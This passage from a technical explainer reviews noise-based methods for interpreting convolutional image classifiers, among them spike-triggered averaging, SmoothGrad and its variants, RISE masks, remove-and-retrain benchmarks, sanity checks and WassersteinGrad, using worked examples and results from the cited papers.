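Wavelet noise did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin used 1,520 wavelets for each of the three colours and kept 600 combinations per colour. They write that the resulting averages resembled their classes better than those from white noise, but the averages' accuracy as templates again fell slightly, from 23.71% to 21.67%.

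Structured noise also makes the pictures harder to interpret. The correlations in any correlated noise show up in the average, and here they come from real digits, so some of the improvement in appearance would occur with any network. Borji and Lin don't report correcting for this. A simple control would run the same noise through a network with random weights and check how digit-like the averages are.

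Noise built from clean digits can also miss things. Clean digits have almost no ink in the corners, so the noise would have almost none there either and would be a poor way to find the planted patch, which white noise found easily. Somebody looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what it looks like, so I think white noise is the better choice for that job, even though it is inefficient.

Structured noise is still very different from real data. When Borji and Lin tested a million Gabor noise images on Fashion-MNIST, the network labelled 484,047 of them as bags and three as sandals. One problem is that the method draws each amount separately, whereas in a real picture of a sandal the amounts depend on one another. An average of three noise images can hardly show what the network has learned about sandals.

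Borji and Lin also generated noise with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Feeding random numbers into the rebuilding half produces new images. They trained two kinds of autoencoder on MNIST for only two passes through the data, so that the images would show only faint traces of digits. About 100 of these images were enough to get recognisable averages, compared with about 10,000 for white noise.

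This is a hundredfold reduction, but a perfect autoencoder would produce realistic digits, which any accurate classifier would label correctly, and the class averages would be mean digits. They would look excellent, but we would learn nothing from them about how the classifier works. The weak autoencoders fall somewhere between this case and white noise, so it isn't clear how much of their speed comes from inputs that are more informative about the network and how much from digit shapes already present in the noise.

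The network's responses can also guide the choice of the next images. *A genetic algorithm to uncover internal representations in biological and artificial brains* (Maiello, 2022) proposed this for both networks and living observers. A genetic algorithm keeps the inputs that did best in one round and recombines them for the next. The initial noise doesn't need to contain digits. But the inputs are no longer independent random draws, so the argument for why averaging recovers a filter no longer applies.

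### A thousand classes

Borji and Lin also tried the method on much larger networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They fed each network a million Gabor noise images, made in the same way as those for CIFAR-10, and used the averages to classify 50,000 photographs, a task where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, had the highest accuracy, at 0.18%. It classified 90 photographs correctly, compared with the 50 expected from guessing. The difference is probably not luck, since such a count varies by about 7 by chance, but it is of no practical use. ResNet-101 got 0.152%. MNASNet and VGG-19 did worse than guessing.

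The labels the networks gave the noise explain much of this. ResNet-152 assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the 1,000 categories, so those categories had no average. DenseNet-201 put all the noise into two categories. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put it all into one, leaving no other category to compare it with. The 8s on MNIST had the same problem, and having more categories makes it worse.

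The test was also rough, because the noise images were 32×32 pixels while the networks had learned from photographs of 224×224 pixels, so every feature in the noise was at the wrong scale. Borji and Lin chose the small size to save computation. They call the results promising and expect them to improve with more noise images and a better way of comparing templates with photographs. More images would fill some of the empty categories, but a category that never comes up in a million images may need a very large number more. Better templates would also help little, because one picture is a poor summary of a class of photographs, as the mean images on CIFAR-10 showed. The experiment gives little reason to think that the method works on large networks.

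### Adding the noise to real examples

The other way to stay close to the training data is to start from real examples and disturb them. Thoret and colleagues do this when they have the training data, and use specially made noise when they don't. They tested their method on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits and on two classifiers of a different kind, one that separates speech from music and one that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the body's electrical activity. They report that the extracted features were easy to interpret in all three cases, and that for convolutional networks their method could match the best interpretation methods of the time in quantitative comparisons.

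The two kinds of disturbance are additive noise and a random mask called "bubbles", which multiplies the image so that only some parts of it remain visible. By testing many masks, one can work out which parts have to be visible for the classifier to give a certain answer.

Bubbles can remove ink from a digit but never add it, because multiplying a blank pixel by anything leaves it blank. They can therefore show that a 7 needs its bar, but not that a stroke closing the loop on the left would turn the 7 into a 9, which additive noise can in principle reveal. Murray and Gold (2004) proved in *Troubles with bubbles* that bubbles recover much less information than ordinary reverse correlation about an observer who adds up weighted pixels with some internal noise. A convolutional network is not such an observer, so the proof doesn't settle which perturbation is better for networks, but the blank-pixel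 problem affects any classifier.

Most of the same group later applied reverse correlation to a classifier that detects sleep deprivation from speech. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 women reading aloud before and after two nights with at most three hours of sleep, and trained a classifier to tell the recordings apart. The difference between the average sounds before and after showed no obvious structure, but the noise analysis of the classifier pointed to changes in the slow rhythms of speech and in the quality of the voice.

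The classifier was right 77% of the time when the test recordings were drawn at random from all the speakers, but only 56% of the time on a speaker who was not in the training data, where guessing would give 50%. A noise picture shows what a classifier uses, and is just as clear when the classifier has learned something that doesn't carry over to other people.

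## How can noise show what a single channel responds to?

The same averaging works for a unit inside the network as for its final answer, as long as the experimenter can read the unit's value. For a first-layer channel of the small MNIST network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a 28×28 image of Gaussian white noise and run the network on it.
2. Read the response of one unit in the channel.
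3. Cut out the 5×5 patch of noise in that unit's receptive field and multiply it by the response.
4. Repeat with new noise, add up the products and divide by the number of patches.
5. Display the result as a 5×5 picture, with mid-grey for zero, lighter pixels where extra brightness raises the response and darker ones where it lowers it.

### 576 patches from one noise image

All the units in a channel share one filter, so we can record the responses of all of them. A first-layer channel has 576 units, each responding to its own patch of noise, so one noise image gives 576 pairs of patch and response. By the earlier formula, estimating a first-layer filter followed by a ReLU with zero bias takes about 5,000 patches for an error of 10%. Using every unit, we can get that many patches from nine noise images instead of 5,000.

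Neighbouring patches overlap, so they are not independent, but their random errors mostly don't repeat, because each pixel of the average comes from a different pixel of the noise image at each position. For the invented edge filter, whose positive and negative weights cancel, 576 overlapping patches give about as accurate an average as 576 separate ones. If the filter instead has 25 equal weights, neighbouring units have very similar responses, and 576 overlapping patches are only about as good as half that number of separate ones.

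A second-layer channel has 8×8 units, so one noise image gives 64 patches of 14×14 pixels. Each of the 500 units after the last pooling step has its own weights and depends on the whole image, so one noise image gives only one sample per unit.

Sharing also fails at the borders of networks that pad the image, or surround it with zeros, to keep the channels from shrinking. Borji and Lin's CIFAR-10 network pads in every convolutional layer. In the last of these layers, every receptive field is 32 pixels wide and extends at least two pixels past the edge of the 32×32 photograph. No two units there receive the same arrangement of photograph and padding, so averaging over positions would mix units that do slightly different things.

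### Filters recovered from a million noise patterns

Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns to each of their two networks and computed spike-triggered averages for single units. They show results for both convolutional layers of the MNIST network, with receptive fields of 5×5 and 14×14 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 network they show four of the six layers, with fields of 3×3, 5×5, 14×14 and 32×32 pixels. They report that the averages contain structure such as oriented edges and resemble the results of other visualisation methods.

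They also compared the averages with the trained weights and concluded that the two are "exactly the same" on both datasets. However, they show only the first-layer weights, where the agreement follows from the earlier proof for Gaussian white noise and would be just as close in a network with random weights. "Exactly" can only refer to the pattern, since the average has an arbitrary scale and some random error.

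Anyone who can read a channel's values can usually read its weights too, and displaying those is quicker. The comparison is still useful as a test of the procedure. Unsuitable noise, a patch cut out one pixel too far to the left, or too few samples would each make the result differ from the known weights. It is better to find such mistakes here than in a deeper layer, where there is no known answer to check against. Borji and Lin don't give the noise level for this experiment, which makes it harder to repeat.

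LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't seem to have a first-hand account of noise averaging on a small convolutional network. The closest LessWrong post, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, starts with an image of random pixels and then applies ten steps of activation maximisation to one channel. The post uses noise only as a starting image, and a later run starts from a black image instead.

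### Silent channels

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Borji and Lin replaced the ReLUs in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, because some filters were "dead" with ReLUs. If a unit's response is 0 for every noise pattern, its spike-triggered average is zero divided by zero.

A strongly negative bias can keep a unit's response at 0 for every noise image. Suppose the unit responds only when its weighted sum is more than five standard deviations above average. Gaussian noise reaches that level about three times in ten million, so a single unit would probably not respond to any of the million noise images. But the 576 units of an MNIST channel would respond about 165 times in total, and the average of the patches that caused those responses would be about ten times as large as its random error. Using every position can therefore show what some of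 these channels respond to, and so can stronger noise.

Switching from ReLU to tanh changes only the scale of the first-layer pictures. In deeper layers it changes more than the scale, because a unit's inputs have already passed through tanh and can include negative values that ReLUs would have set to 0. The deeper pictures therefore describe a different network from the one with ReLUs. Borji and Lin don't say whether they retrained the network after the switch, but retraining would also have given them a different network.

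A simpler solution would have been to keep the ReLUs and record the weighted sum just before the last one. This sum varies even if the unit's output is always 0. For a first-layer unit, the average of the noise multiplied by this sum is exactly σ²w, whatever the bias. The experimenter should still report that the channel was silent, because the noise pictures may be unreliable for a channel that responds to photographs but never to noise.

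### Deeper layers

A first-layer filter is a small image because its inputs are pixels. The inputs of a second-layer filter are the first layer's channels. *Visualizing Weights*, another Distill article, describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for position and one each for the input and output channels. One second-layer channel of the MNIST network therefore has 5×5×20 weights, which mean little unless we know what the 20 input channels respond to. The noise average for the same channel is a 14×14-pixel image, so it can't be "the same" as the weights.

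The two are related, however. Let s be the weighted sum before the second-layer ReLU. Apart from the bias, it consists of 500 pooled values p_kq, one for each input channel k and position q, each multiplied by its weight W_kq. The averages add up in the same way:

average of ε·s = sum over all k and q of W_kq × (average of ε·p_kq)

A pooled value is the largest of four neighbouring first-layer responses, so its average is a blend of four copies of filter k, shifted by up to one pixel. The second-layer picture is therefore a sum of 500 slightly blurred copies of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its second-layer weight and placed at its position in the 14×14 field. If the first layer contains edge filters, this sum can show a corner or a curve.

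The formula turns 500 weights into 196 pixels, so the weights can change in at least 304 independent ways without changing the picture. Two channels can have the same average but respond quite differently to photographs, and adding more noise would not reveal the difference.

Spike-triggered covariance, described earlier, can recover some of what the average misses. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) reports using it on a model of the visual cortex, with 500,000 random colour frames of 10×10 pixels. Each of the four example units had several patterns that excited it and others that suppressed it. The exciting patterns for a unit had similar orientations but differed in the width and position of their stripes. A single average would have merged them or cancelled them out. Borji and Lin leave this kind of analysis of their networks to future work.

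### Isolating a channel on a real image

Noise averages show what a channel responds to in general. On a particular photograph, we can see where a channel responds by enlarging its grid of responses to the size of the image. It is harder to see what the channel responds to there, because a patch of grass, for example, has a colour, a texture and many small edges, any of which could cause the response.

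Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, separate these properties by altering the photograph until only one channel in the layer still responds. They use gradient descent to find the image that minimises the sum of three terms:

- the difference between the chosen channel's responses to the new image and to the original
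- the total response of all the other channels in the layer, multiplied by a constant α
- the total size of the pixel values, multiplied by a constant β, which removes leftover specks that have little effect on any channel

The first two terms are measured relative to the responses to the original photograph. One example comes from the first layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network. The original image contained almost every colour, and the altered image contained only green. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the channel responds purely to green, which the location of its responses would not have shown.

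They compared their images with those from three older methods, which trace a response back to the pixels. Their own images reproduced the chosen channel's responses much better, as expected, since only their procedure directly minimises the difference from the original responses.

Silencing the other channels was harder in some layers than in others. The remaining error was 0.55 and 0.34 in the second and third of the network's five blocks of layers, and 0.07 in the last two. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is because channels in the middle of the network are more closely related to one another. But the error is a mean squared response, so it also depends on how large the responses in each block normally are.

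The result also depends on which other channels the layer contains. If two channels respond to the same edge, the procedure has to trade off exciting one against suppressing the other, because no image can do both. The altered image therefore shows what distinguishes a channel from the rest of its layer, which may be only part of what the channel responds to.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) ask which channels matter for the network's answer on a given image. They disturb the channels directly instead of the input, multiplying all of each channel's responses by its own number between 0 and 1 before passing them to the next layer. They then look for the best set of channels to keep at each of 21 set sizes, from 1 to 528.

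To show what the chosen channels contain, they compare images reconstructed from the layer's responses before and after masking. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* include these comparisons for about 40 ImageNet photographs. They keep between 1 and 100 channels for each photograph, and only one for 17 of them, including those of a banana, a schooner and a golden retriever. The later layers never received input from a single channel during training, so this method has the same weakness as white noise, and the banana result does not show that the network has a banana channel.

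*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) makes several noisy copies of a photograph, as in SmoothGrad, and averages the derivatives of the class score with respect to each channel's responses. It uses these averages to calculate one weight per channel. The map is the sum of the channels' response grids, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values set to 0. The user can also ask for a map of one channel, or of a few units within it.

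The noise hardly changes the map for a single channel. The map is the channel's response grid multiplied by one number, and the noise only changes that number. A map of a few units is the same grid with all other units set to 0. Omeiza and colleagues show maps for three randomly chosen channels of VGG-16, made with five noisy copies at σ = 0.3, and note that some may be blank. A blank map could mean that the channel didn't respond to this photograph, or that its weight was zero or negative. They tested the method on only a few images and judged the results by eye.

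### Channels that respond together

A network with hundreds of channels would be easier to study if we could sort its channels into groups. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation* proposes grouping units whose responses tend to rise and fall together when the input is noisy.

Let J be the matrix of all the units' gradients, with one row per unit and one column per pixel. If the noise is weak enough for the network to be approximately linear around an image, the covariance matrix of the units' responses is approximately JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. For white noise with variance σ², this is σ²JJᵀ, so each entry is σ² times the dot product of two units' gradients.

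With σ = 1, for example, three units with the gradients (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1) have the covariance matrix

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Unit 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unit 3** | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Units 1 and 3 form one group and unit 2 forms another. In a larger network, one would reorder the units until the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal. The comment then suggests finding changes to the image that affect one block but not another, to show what each block does. It also suggests training networks to have more entries near zero, so the groups are easier to separate.

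The method would need adjusting for a convolutional network, because two units in the same channel have zero covariance under white noise if their receptive fields don't overlap, even though they respond to the same pattern. Without this change, it would partly sort units by their position in the image. Two channels might also contain the same edge filter shifted by a pixel or two, so one would have to compare each pair of channels at several shifts, rather than only at the same position, and keep the largest covariance.

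One commenter was curious whether the idea works in practice, and said it certainly shouldn't work every time. No one in the replies reported testing it. The post is about a random graph of 50,000 variables, not a trained network. The closest test seems to be by Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. These networks were fully connected, so they had no channels, and the inputs were test digits without noise.

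Lange and colleagues measured the similarity of units in several ways. One was JJᵀ averaged over the test digits, which is the comment's matrix for white noise without the factor σ². Another was the covariance of the units' responses across the digits. They then used a standard algorithm to divide each layer into groups, and it rarely found more than six. The two measures gave fairly similar groups in trained networks but much less similar ones in untrained networks, so the agreement came from training.

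However, these groups had little in common with the groups that Lange and colleagues found by measuring how units affect the network's output. Units that respond to the same things in the image don't necessarily affect the output in the same way. Clear groups also aren't always interesting. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, made the groups much more distinct, mainly by producing sets of near-identical units.

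Noise averages also show what drives a channel but not how the channel affects the network's answer. Finding that out requires changing the channel itself. Borji and Lin did this in the MNIST network by raising the biases of its channels, with larger increases for more active channels, while the network classified digits mixed with noise. Raising the biases in the second convolutional layer made 3s easier to recognise but 0s and 1s harder. In the first layer, raising or lowering the biases almost always made every digit harder to recognise, perhaps because all the digits depend on the same simple filters.

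They also used noise to choose how to change a layer's responses. In the CIFAR-10 network, they averaged the last convolutional layer's responses to all the noise images labelled "car", then added this average to the layer's responses to a photograph of a frog. The network labelled the frog a car. This method worked easily for some target classes, such as cats and birds, and less well for others, such as horses.

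## What does noise added to a real image show?

Adding noise to one real image instead of a blank field gives an attribution map for that image. These maps usually start from the gradient of the class score, which is hard to interpret on its own.

### Why the plain gradient looks speckled

For a photograph of a gazelle, the gradient of the "gazelle" score is often larger on the animal than elsewhere, but specks of large gradient also appear all over the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that the specks appear because the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. They moved gradually from one photograph to a copy with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01, which looks the same to a person. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked fluctuated strongly.

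ReLUs can make the slope at a pixel jump even though the score hardly moves. The slope is a sum over all the routes from that pixel to the score. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every ReLU on the route is on. A slight change to the image can switch some ReLUs on or off, which adds routes to the sum or removes them.

Suppose that as one pixel gets brighter, the score rises with a slope of 5 over the first 0.01, falls with a slope of −3 over the next 0.01, and keeps alternating. The average slope is 1, but the gradient is either 5 or −3, depending on the pixel's exact value. If the score zigzags differently for each pixel, the gradient map looks random at fine scales.

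The specks could also be accurate, because the network might depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge this and call their own explanation a conjecture.

### SmoothGrad and its variants

If zigzags cause the specks, averaging the gradient over a small neighbourhood of the image should remove most of them. This is what SmoothGrad does:

SmoothGrad map = (∇f_c(x + ε₁) + ∇f_c(x + ε₂) + … + ∇f_c(x + ε_n)) / n

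1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the class score with a backward pass.
3. Repeat this n times and average the gradients, pixel by pixel.
4. Display the average as a heat map, capping the few most extreme values so that they don't leave the rest of the map black.

In the zigzag example, noise with σ = 0.1 covers many teeth, so the average is close to 1. Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye.

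They also found that the way a map is displayed affects what people see in it. Taking absolute values made the maps of photographs clearer, perhaps because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one give slopes of opposite sign. On MNIST the ink is always bright, so the sign is informative. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which makes it sharper, but then a pixel with the value 0 never shows up. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

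Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on a small MNIST network and on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network. They inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on objects with a plain background. SmoothGrad improved the maps most for those images. However, these judgements are all visual, and a map can look better without describing the network more accurately.

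Two variants combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the squared version is the default in the published SmoothGrad code, although the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe it.

The choice of method matters a lot when slopes change sign. If a pixel's slope is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. If the slope is always 2, SmoothGrad gives 2, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 4 and VarGrad gives 0. VarGrad's map would therefore be blank for a linear class score, however much the score depended on the pixels.

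### The same map without gradients

Stein's lemma also lets us estimate a SmoothGrad map from class scores alone. We multiply each noise pattern by the score it produced, average the products and divide by σ². Subtracting the clean image's score from each score before multiplying reduces sampling error by removing a large constant, and doesn't change the expected result. The lemma gives only the average gradient, so this method doesn't work for the squared or variance versions.

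Adding noise to a real image again takes many more runs than computing a gradient. If the score is exactly linear near the image, one gradient gives the whole map, while the average of products takes about 78,000 runs to get within 10% of it for an MNIST digit.

Fitting a linear model to the scores by least squares is more efficient in this case. It needs only 785 runs for the digit, one for each pixel and one for the constant. This is close to LIME, a popular method that explains one answer by fitting a simple model to the network's responses near that input. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is equivalent to C-LIME, their simplified version of LIME without the weighting by distance or the penalty for using many features.

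They compared C-LIME with SmoothGrad on small networks with 2, 11 or 15 inputs, such as a company's financial figures, and the two explanations agreed after about 100 noisy copies. We can't expect 100 to be enough for an image, because a linear fit to hundreds of pixels isn't unique with so few copies. Agreement took more copies for a network that they had stopped training early, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

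Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both explanations are stable when the number of copies is large. The difference between the maps of two similar images has an upper limit proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by σ. More noise therefore makes the map more stable, but the map then describes a more heavily blurred network.

### Hiding pixels instead

Adding weak noise to an image tests how the network responds to slight changes, while covering part of the image tests how it responds when that part is missing. Zeiler and Fergus used the simplest version of covering, called occlusion, when they slid a grey square across photographs.

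RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers many places at once. It makes each mask from a small random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarged smoothly to the size of the image. It then multiplies the image by the mask, records the class score, and averages the masks weighted by their scores:

RISE value of pixel i = (f(x·m₁)·m₁ᵢ + f(x·m₂)·m₂ᵢ + … + f(x·m_N)·m_Nᵢ) / (N × average of m)

Here m_kᵢ is the value of mask k at pixel i, from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible. The formula is much like a spike-triggered average, with masks in place of noise. When the masks contain only 0s and 1s, the formula estimates the average score over the masks that leave pixel i visible.

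The methods can disagree. Suppose an image has three pixels and its score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, so the third pixel has no effect. If the first two pixels both equal 1, their sum is above the cap, so the gradient is zero everywhere and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 is practically zero too. Hiding one pixel at a time doesn't change the score either. But if RISE hides each pixel independently half the time, it gives the pixels values of 1, 1 and 0.75, because the score falls to 0 when the first two are both hidden. The third pixel's 0.75 is the average score over all masks, so only differences from that average indicate a pixel's effect.

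Like the bubbles method, a mask that turns pixels black can't show that the absence of a stroke matters. The result also depends on how the mask hides the pixels. *DECAF* (You, 2026) measured how strongly ImageNet classifiers reacted to a change of background as the images were gradually revealed. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%, but hardly changed the part that agreed with the final effect.

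RISE also needs more forward passes than occlusion. In You's comparison, RISE used 256 per image and occlusion used 49, while SmoothGrad used 16 forward and 16 backward passes.

### Removing the important pixels and retraining

One way to test a map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network has never seen images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall whichever pixels we remove. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%.

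Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains new networks for every test. They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered images. They repeated this for 18 kinds of map and five removal levels on each of three datasets. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should leave little for the new networks to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates a better map.

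The table shows accuracy on Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes) after removing 90% of the pixels. The SmoothGrad maps and their variants use 15 noisy copies of each image.

| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| At random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
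| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy on Food-101 by only 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell far more when the pixels were chosen at random or ranked by the two variants.

The plain maps probably did worse than random partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked them by signed value. The 10% of pixels that remained were therefore the ones with the most negative slopes, which can matter as much as the most positive ones. When they squared a single gradient before ranking, the result became slightly better than random. The sign doesn't explain why averaging squared gradients did so much better, and they leave that question open.

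Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that the benchmark favours blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can largely make up for scattered holes but not for one large hole. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, accuracy was 70.99% after removing half the pixels at random and 28.15% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice of pixels used any information about the network.

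Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, which can't add information about the network either. In 76 of 81 comparisons, accuracy fell, which counts as an improvement. A variant of the benchmark called ROAD, designed to remove other biases, gave the same result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar result on CIFAR-10: smoothing one method's maps brought its result level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth.

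Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while other maps removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the variants' large advantage may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Song and colleagues still consider the benchmark usable, but recommend reporting each map's blurriness alongside its score.

### Randomising the weights

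Another test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replace a trained network's weights with random ones and make the map again. They randomise one layer at a time, and also cumulatively until no trained weights remain. If the map stays the same, we can't learn much about the trained network from it. A companion test compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the three measures they used to compare maps: the rank correlation of the pixels, a standard index of structural similarity, and the correlation of edge directions.

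According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot under cumulative randomisation, Integrated Gradients maps changed much less, and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. The textbook describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector, which would explain why its maps look sharp.

Multiplying by the image is a likely reason for the result with Integrated Gradients. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map of gradient times image for a network trained on randomised MNIST data. The digit 3 is still visible because it comes from the image, whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the multiplication from several methods, including Integrated Gradients. Every method that left the gradients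 unmodified during the backward pass then responded to randomised weights.

The same work suggests a reason for caution about the methods that pass. Randomising the weights may make the network's response less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, and that noise alone can change a map. A method can also pass without explaining anything. For example, a picture of random numbers computed from the weights would change completely with every new set of weights.

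Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues the outcome depends on the task. Its tests use images that combine several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should highlight that object. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either.

### Does noise move the map sideways?

SmoothGrad averages the noisy maps pixel by pixel, which works best if noise changes the brightness of features but not their position. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, claim that noise also shifts their position. If the same bright spot lies at pixel 3, 4 or 5 in three noisy maps, averaging spreads it faintly across all three pixels.

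For convolutional networks, their argument follows the noise through each step:

- **Convolution.** Gaussian noise stays Gaussian, and its standard deviation becomes σ times the length of the filter. For the invented edge filter this gives the √20·σ from earlier.
- **ReLU.** Noise sometimes switches on a unit that is off for the clean image. The backward pass then runs through that unit and adds its filter to the map in a place where the clean gradient had nothing.
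- **Max pooling.** The backward pass goes only to the largest value in each block. If noise makes a different value the largest, that part of the gradient moves to the new position.

Only the last step literally moves anything sideways, and Essafouri and colleagues describe it in words without deriving it. In the small MNIST network, a change of winner can move a route by at most three pixels, one in the first pooling step and two in the second. Larger networks with more pooling steps allow larger shifts.

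Instead of averaging the noisy maps, WassersteinGrad treats each one as a pile of sand. It takes the absolute value of every gradient and scales each map to sum to 1. It then bases the distance between two maps on the least work needed to rearrange one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the square of the distance moved. The result is the map with the smallest total work to all the noisy maps, called their Wasserstein barycentre. If three noisy maps each have a single spot, at pixels 3, 4 and 5, the barycentre is a single spot at pixel 4. If the spots are at pixels 3, 4 and 8, it is a spot at pixel 5, where none of the noisy maps had anything. To make the computation feasible, the method adds a term that slightly smooths the solution. Taking absolute values loses the sign, so a second version multiplies the clean gradient by the barycentre.

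Essafouri and colleagues tested this on a weather model for France with a grid spacing of about 2.5 km. They added noise to the high-altitude wind and mapped its influence on the forecast of rain over Paris. At noise levels that increased the forecast error by less than 1%, the centre of the map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or about four to six grid points. When the model fed its own forecasts back in to predict five hours ahead, the brightest point moved by up to about 115 km.

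These shifts don't show that features moved, because the centre and the brightest point would also change if noise independently brightened some points and dimmed others. Essafouri and colleagues computed the rearrangement of the clean map into a noisy one that required the least movement, and found that brightness moved to nearby points in a structured pattern. But this method favours short moves whatever caused the change. The experiment also doesn't test the pooling explanation, because the weather model shrinks its grid with convolutions that skip positions, not with max pooling, and contains attention layers, for which the researchers give a separate argument.

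The evidence that WassersteinGrad gives better maps than SmoothGrad is mixed. Faithfulness was measured by how often hiding the highest-ranked 1% to 15% of points changed the forecast more than hiding random points did. For forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. Even this small lead could come from blur, since hiding a compact region tends to remove more information than hiding scattered points.

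Essafouri and colleagues report that, for predictions one hour ahead, WassersteinGrad's pattern changed about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's when they disturbed the input. Increasing the smoothing term made it even more stable, so some of the gain probably comes from smoothing. The plain barycentre was less concentrated than a SmoothGrad map, even though the method is meant to prevent blurring. Multiplying it by the clean gradient made it much more concentrated but removed most of the stability.

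A more direct test of the pooling explanation would compare two image classifiers that are identical except that one uses max pooling and the other average pooling. Average pooling combines the values from all positions in a window instead of selecting the largest, so if max pooling causes the shifts, they should be much smaller in the network with average pooling.

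## How is the noise level chosen?

If the noise is weak, the gradients stay close to the gradient at the starting image, and a unit that is inactive there may stay inactive in every sample. Strong noise makes the average cover images unlike any in the training data. The best level lies between these extremes and depends on the unit, the image and how many samples one can compute.

### A unit with a threshold

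Take the filter w = (1, 0, −1) again, but give the unit a bias of −2, so that the ReLU fires only when the filter output exceeds 2. On the blank image the unit is off and its gradient is zero. Under noise, the filter output varies with a standard deviation of √2·σ and sometimes passes the threshold. The gradient is then w, and otherwise it is zero, so Stein's lemma gives

average of ε·f(ε) = σ² × (probability that the unit is active) × w

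The last column of the table gives the number of noise patterns needed to reduce the sampling error at the first pixel to 10% of its true value.

| σ | Unit active | Average of noise × response | Patterns for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | (0.0006, 0, −0.0006) | 99,000 |
| 1 | 8% | (0.079, 0, −0.079) | 3,400 |
| 2 | 24% | (0.96, 0, −0.96) | 1,200 |

Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 2 makes the average about 1,600 times larger. A factor of 16 comes from σ² and a factor of about 100 from the higher activation rate. The relative error matters more than the size, because we rescale the picture to display it. This error is large at σ = 0.5, where we would expect the unit to respond to only about two of 1,000 patterns, and to none in one experiment out of ten.

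In every row, reaching a 10% error takes between 230 and 300 patterns that activate the unit. The number of activating patterns is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the total number of patterns.

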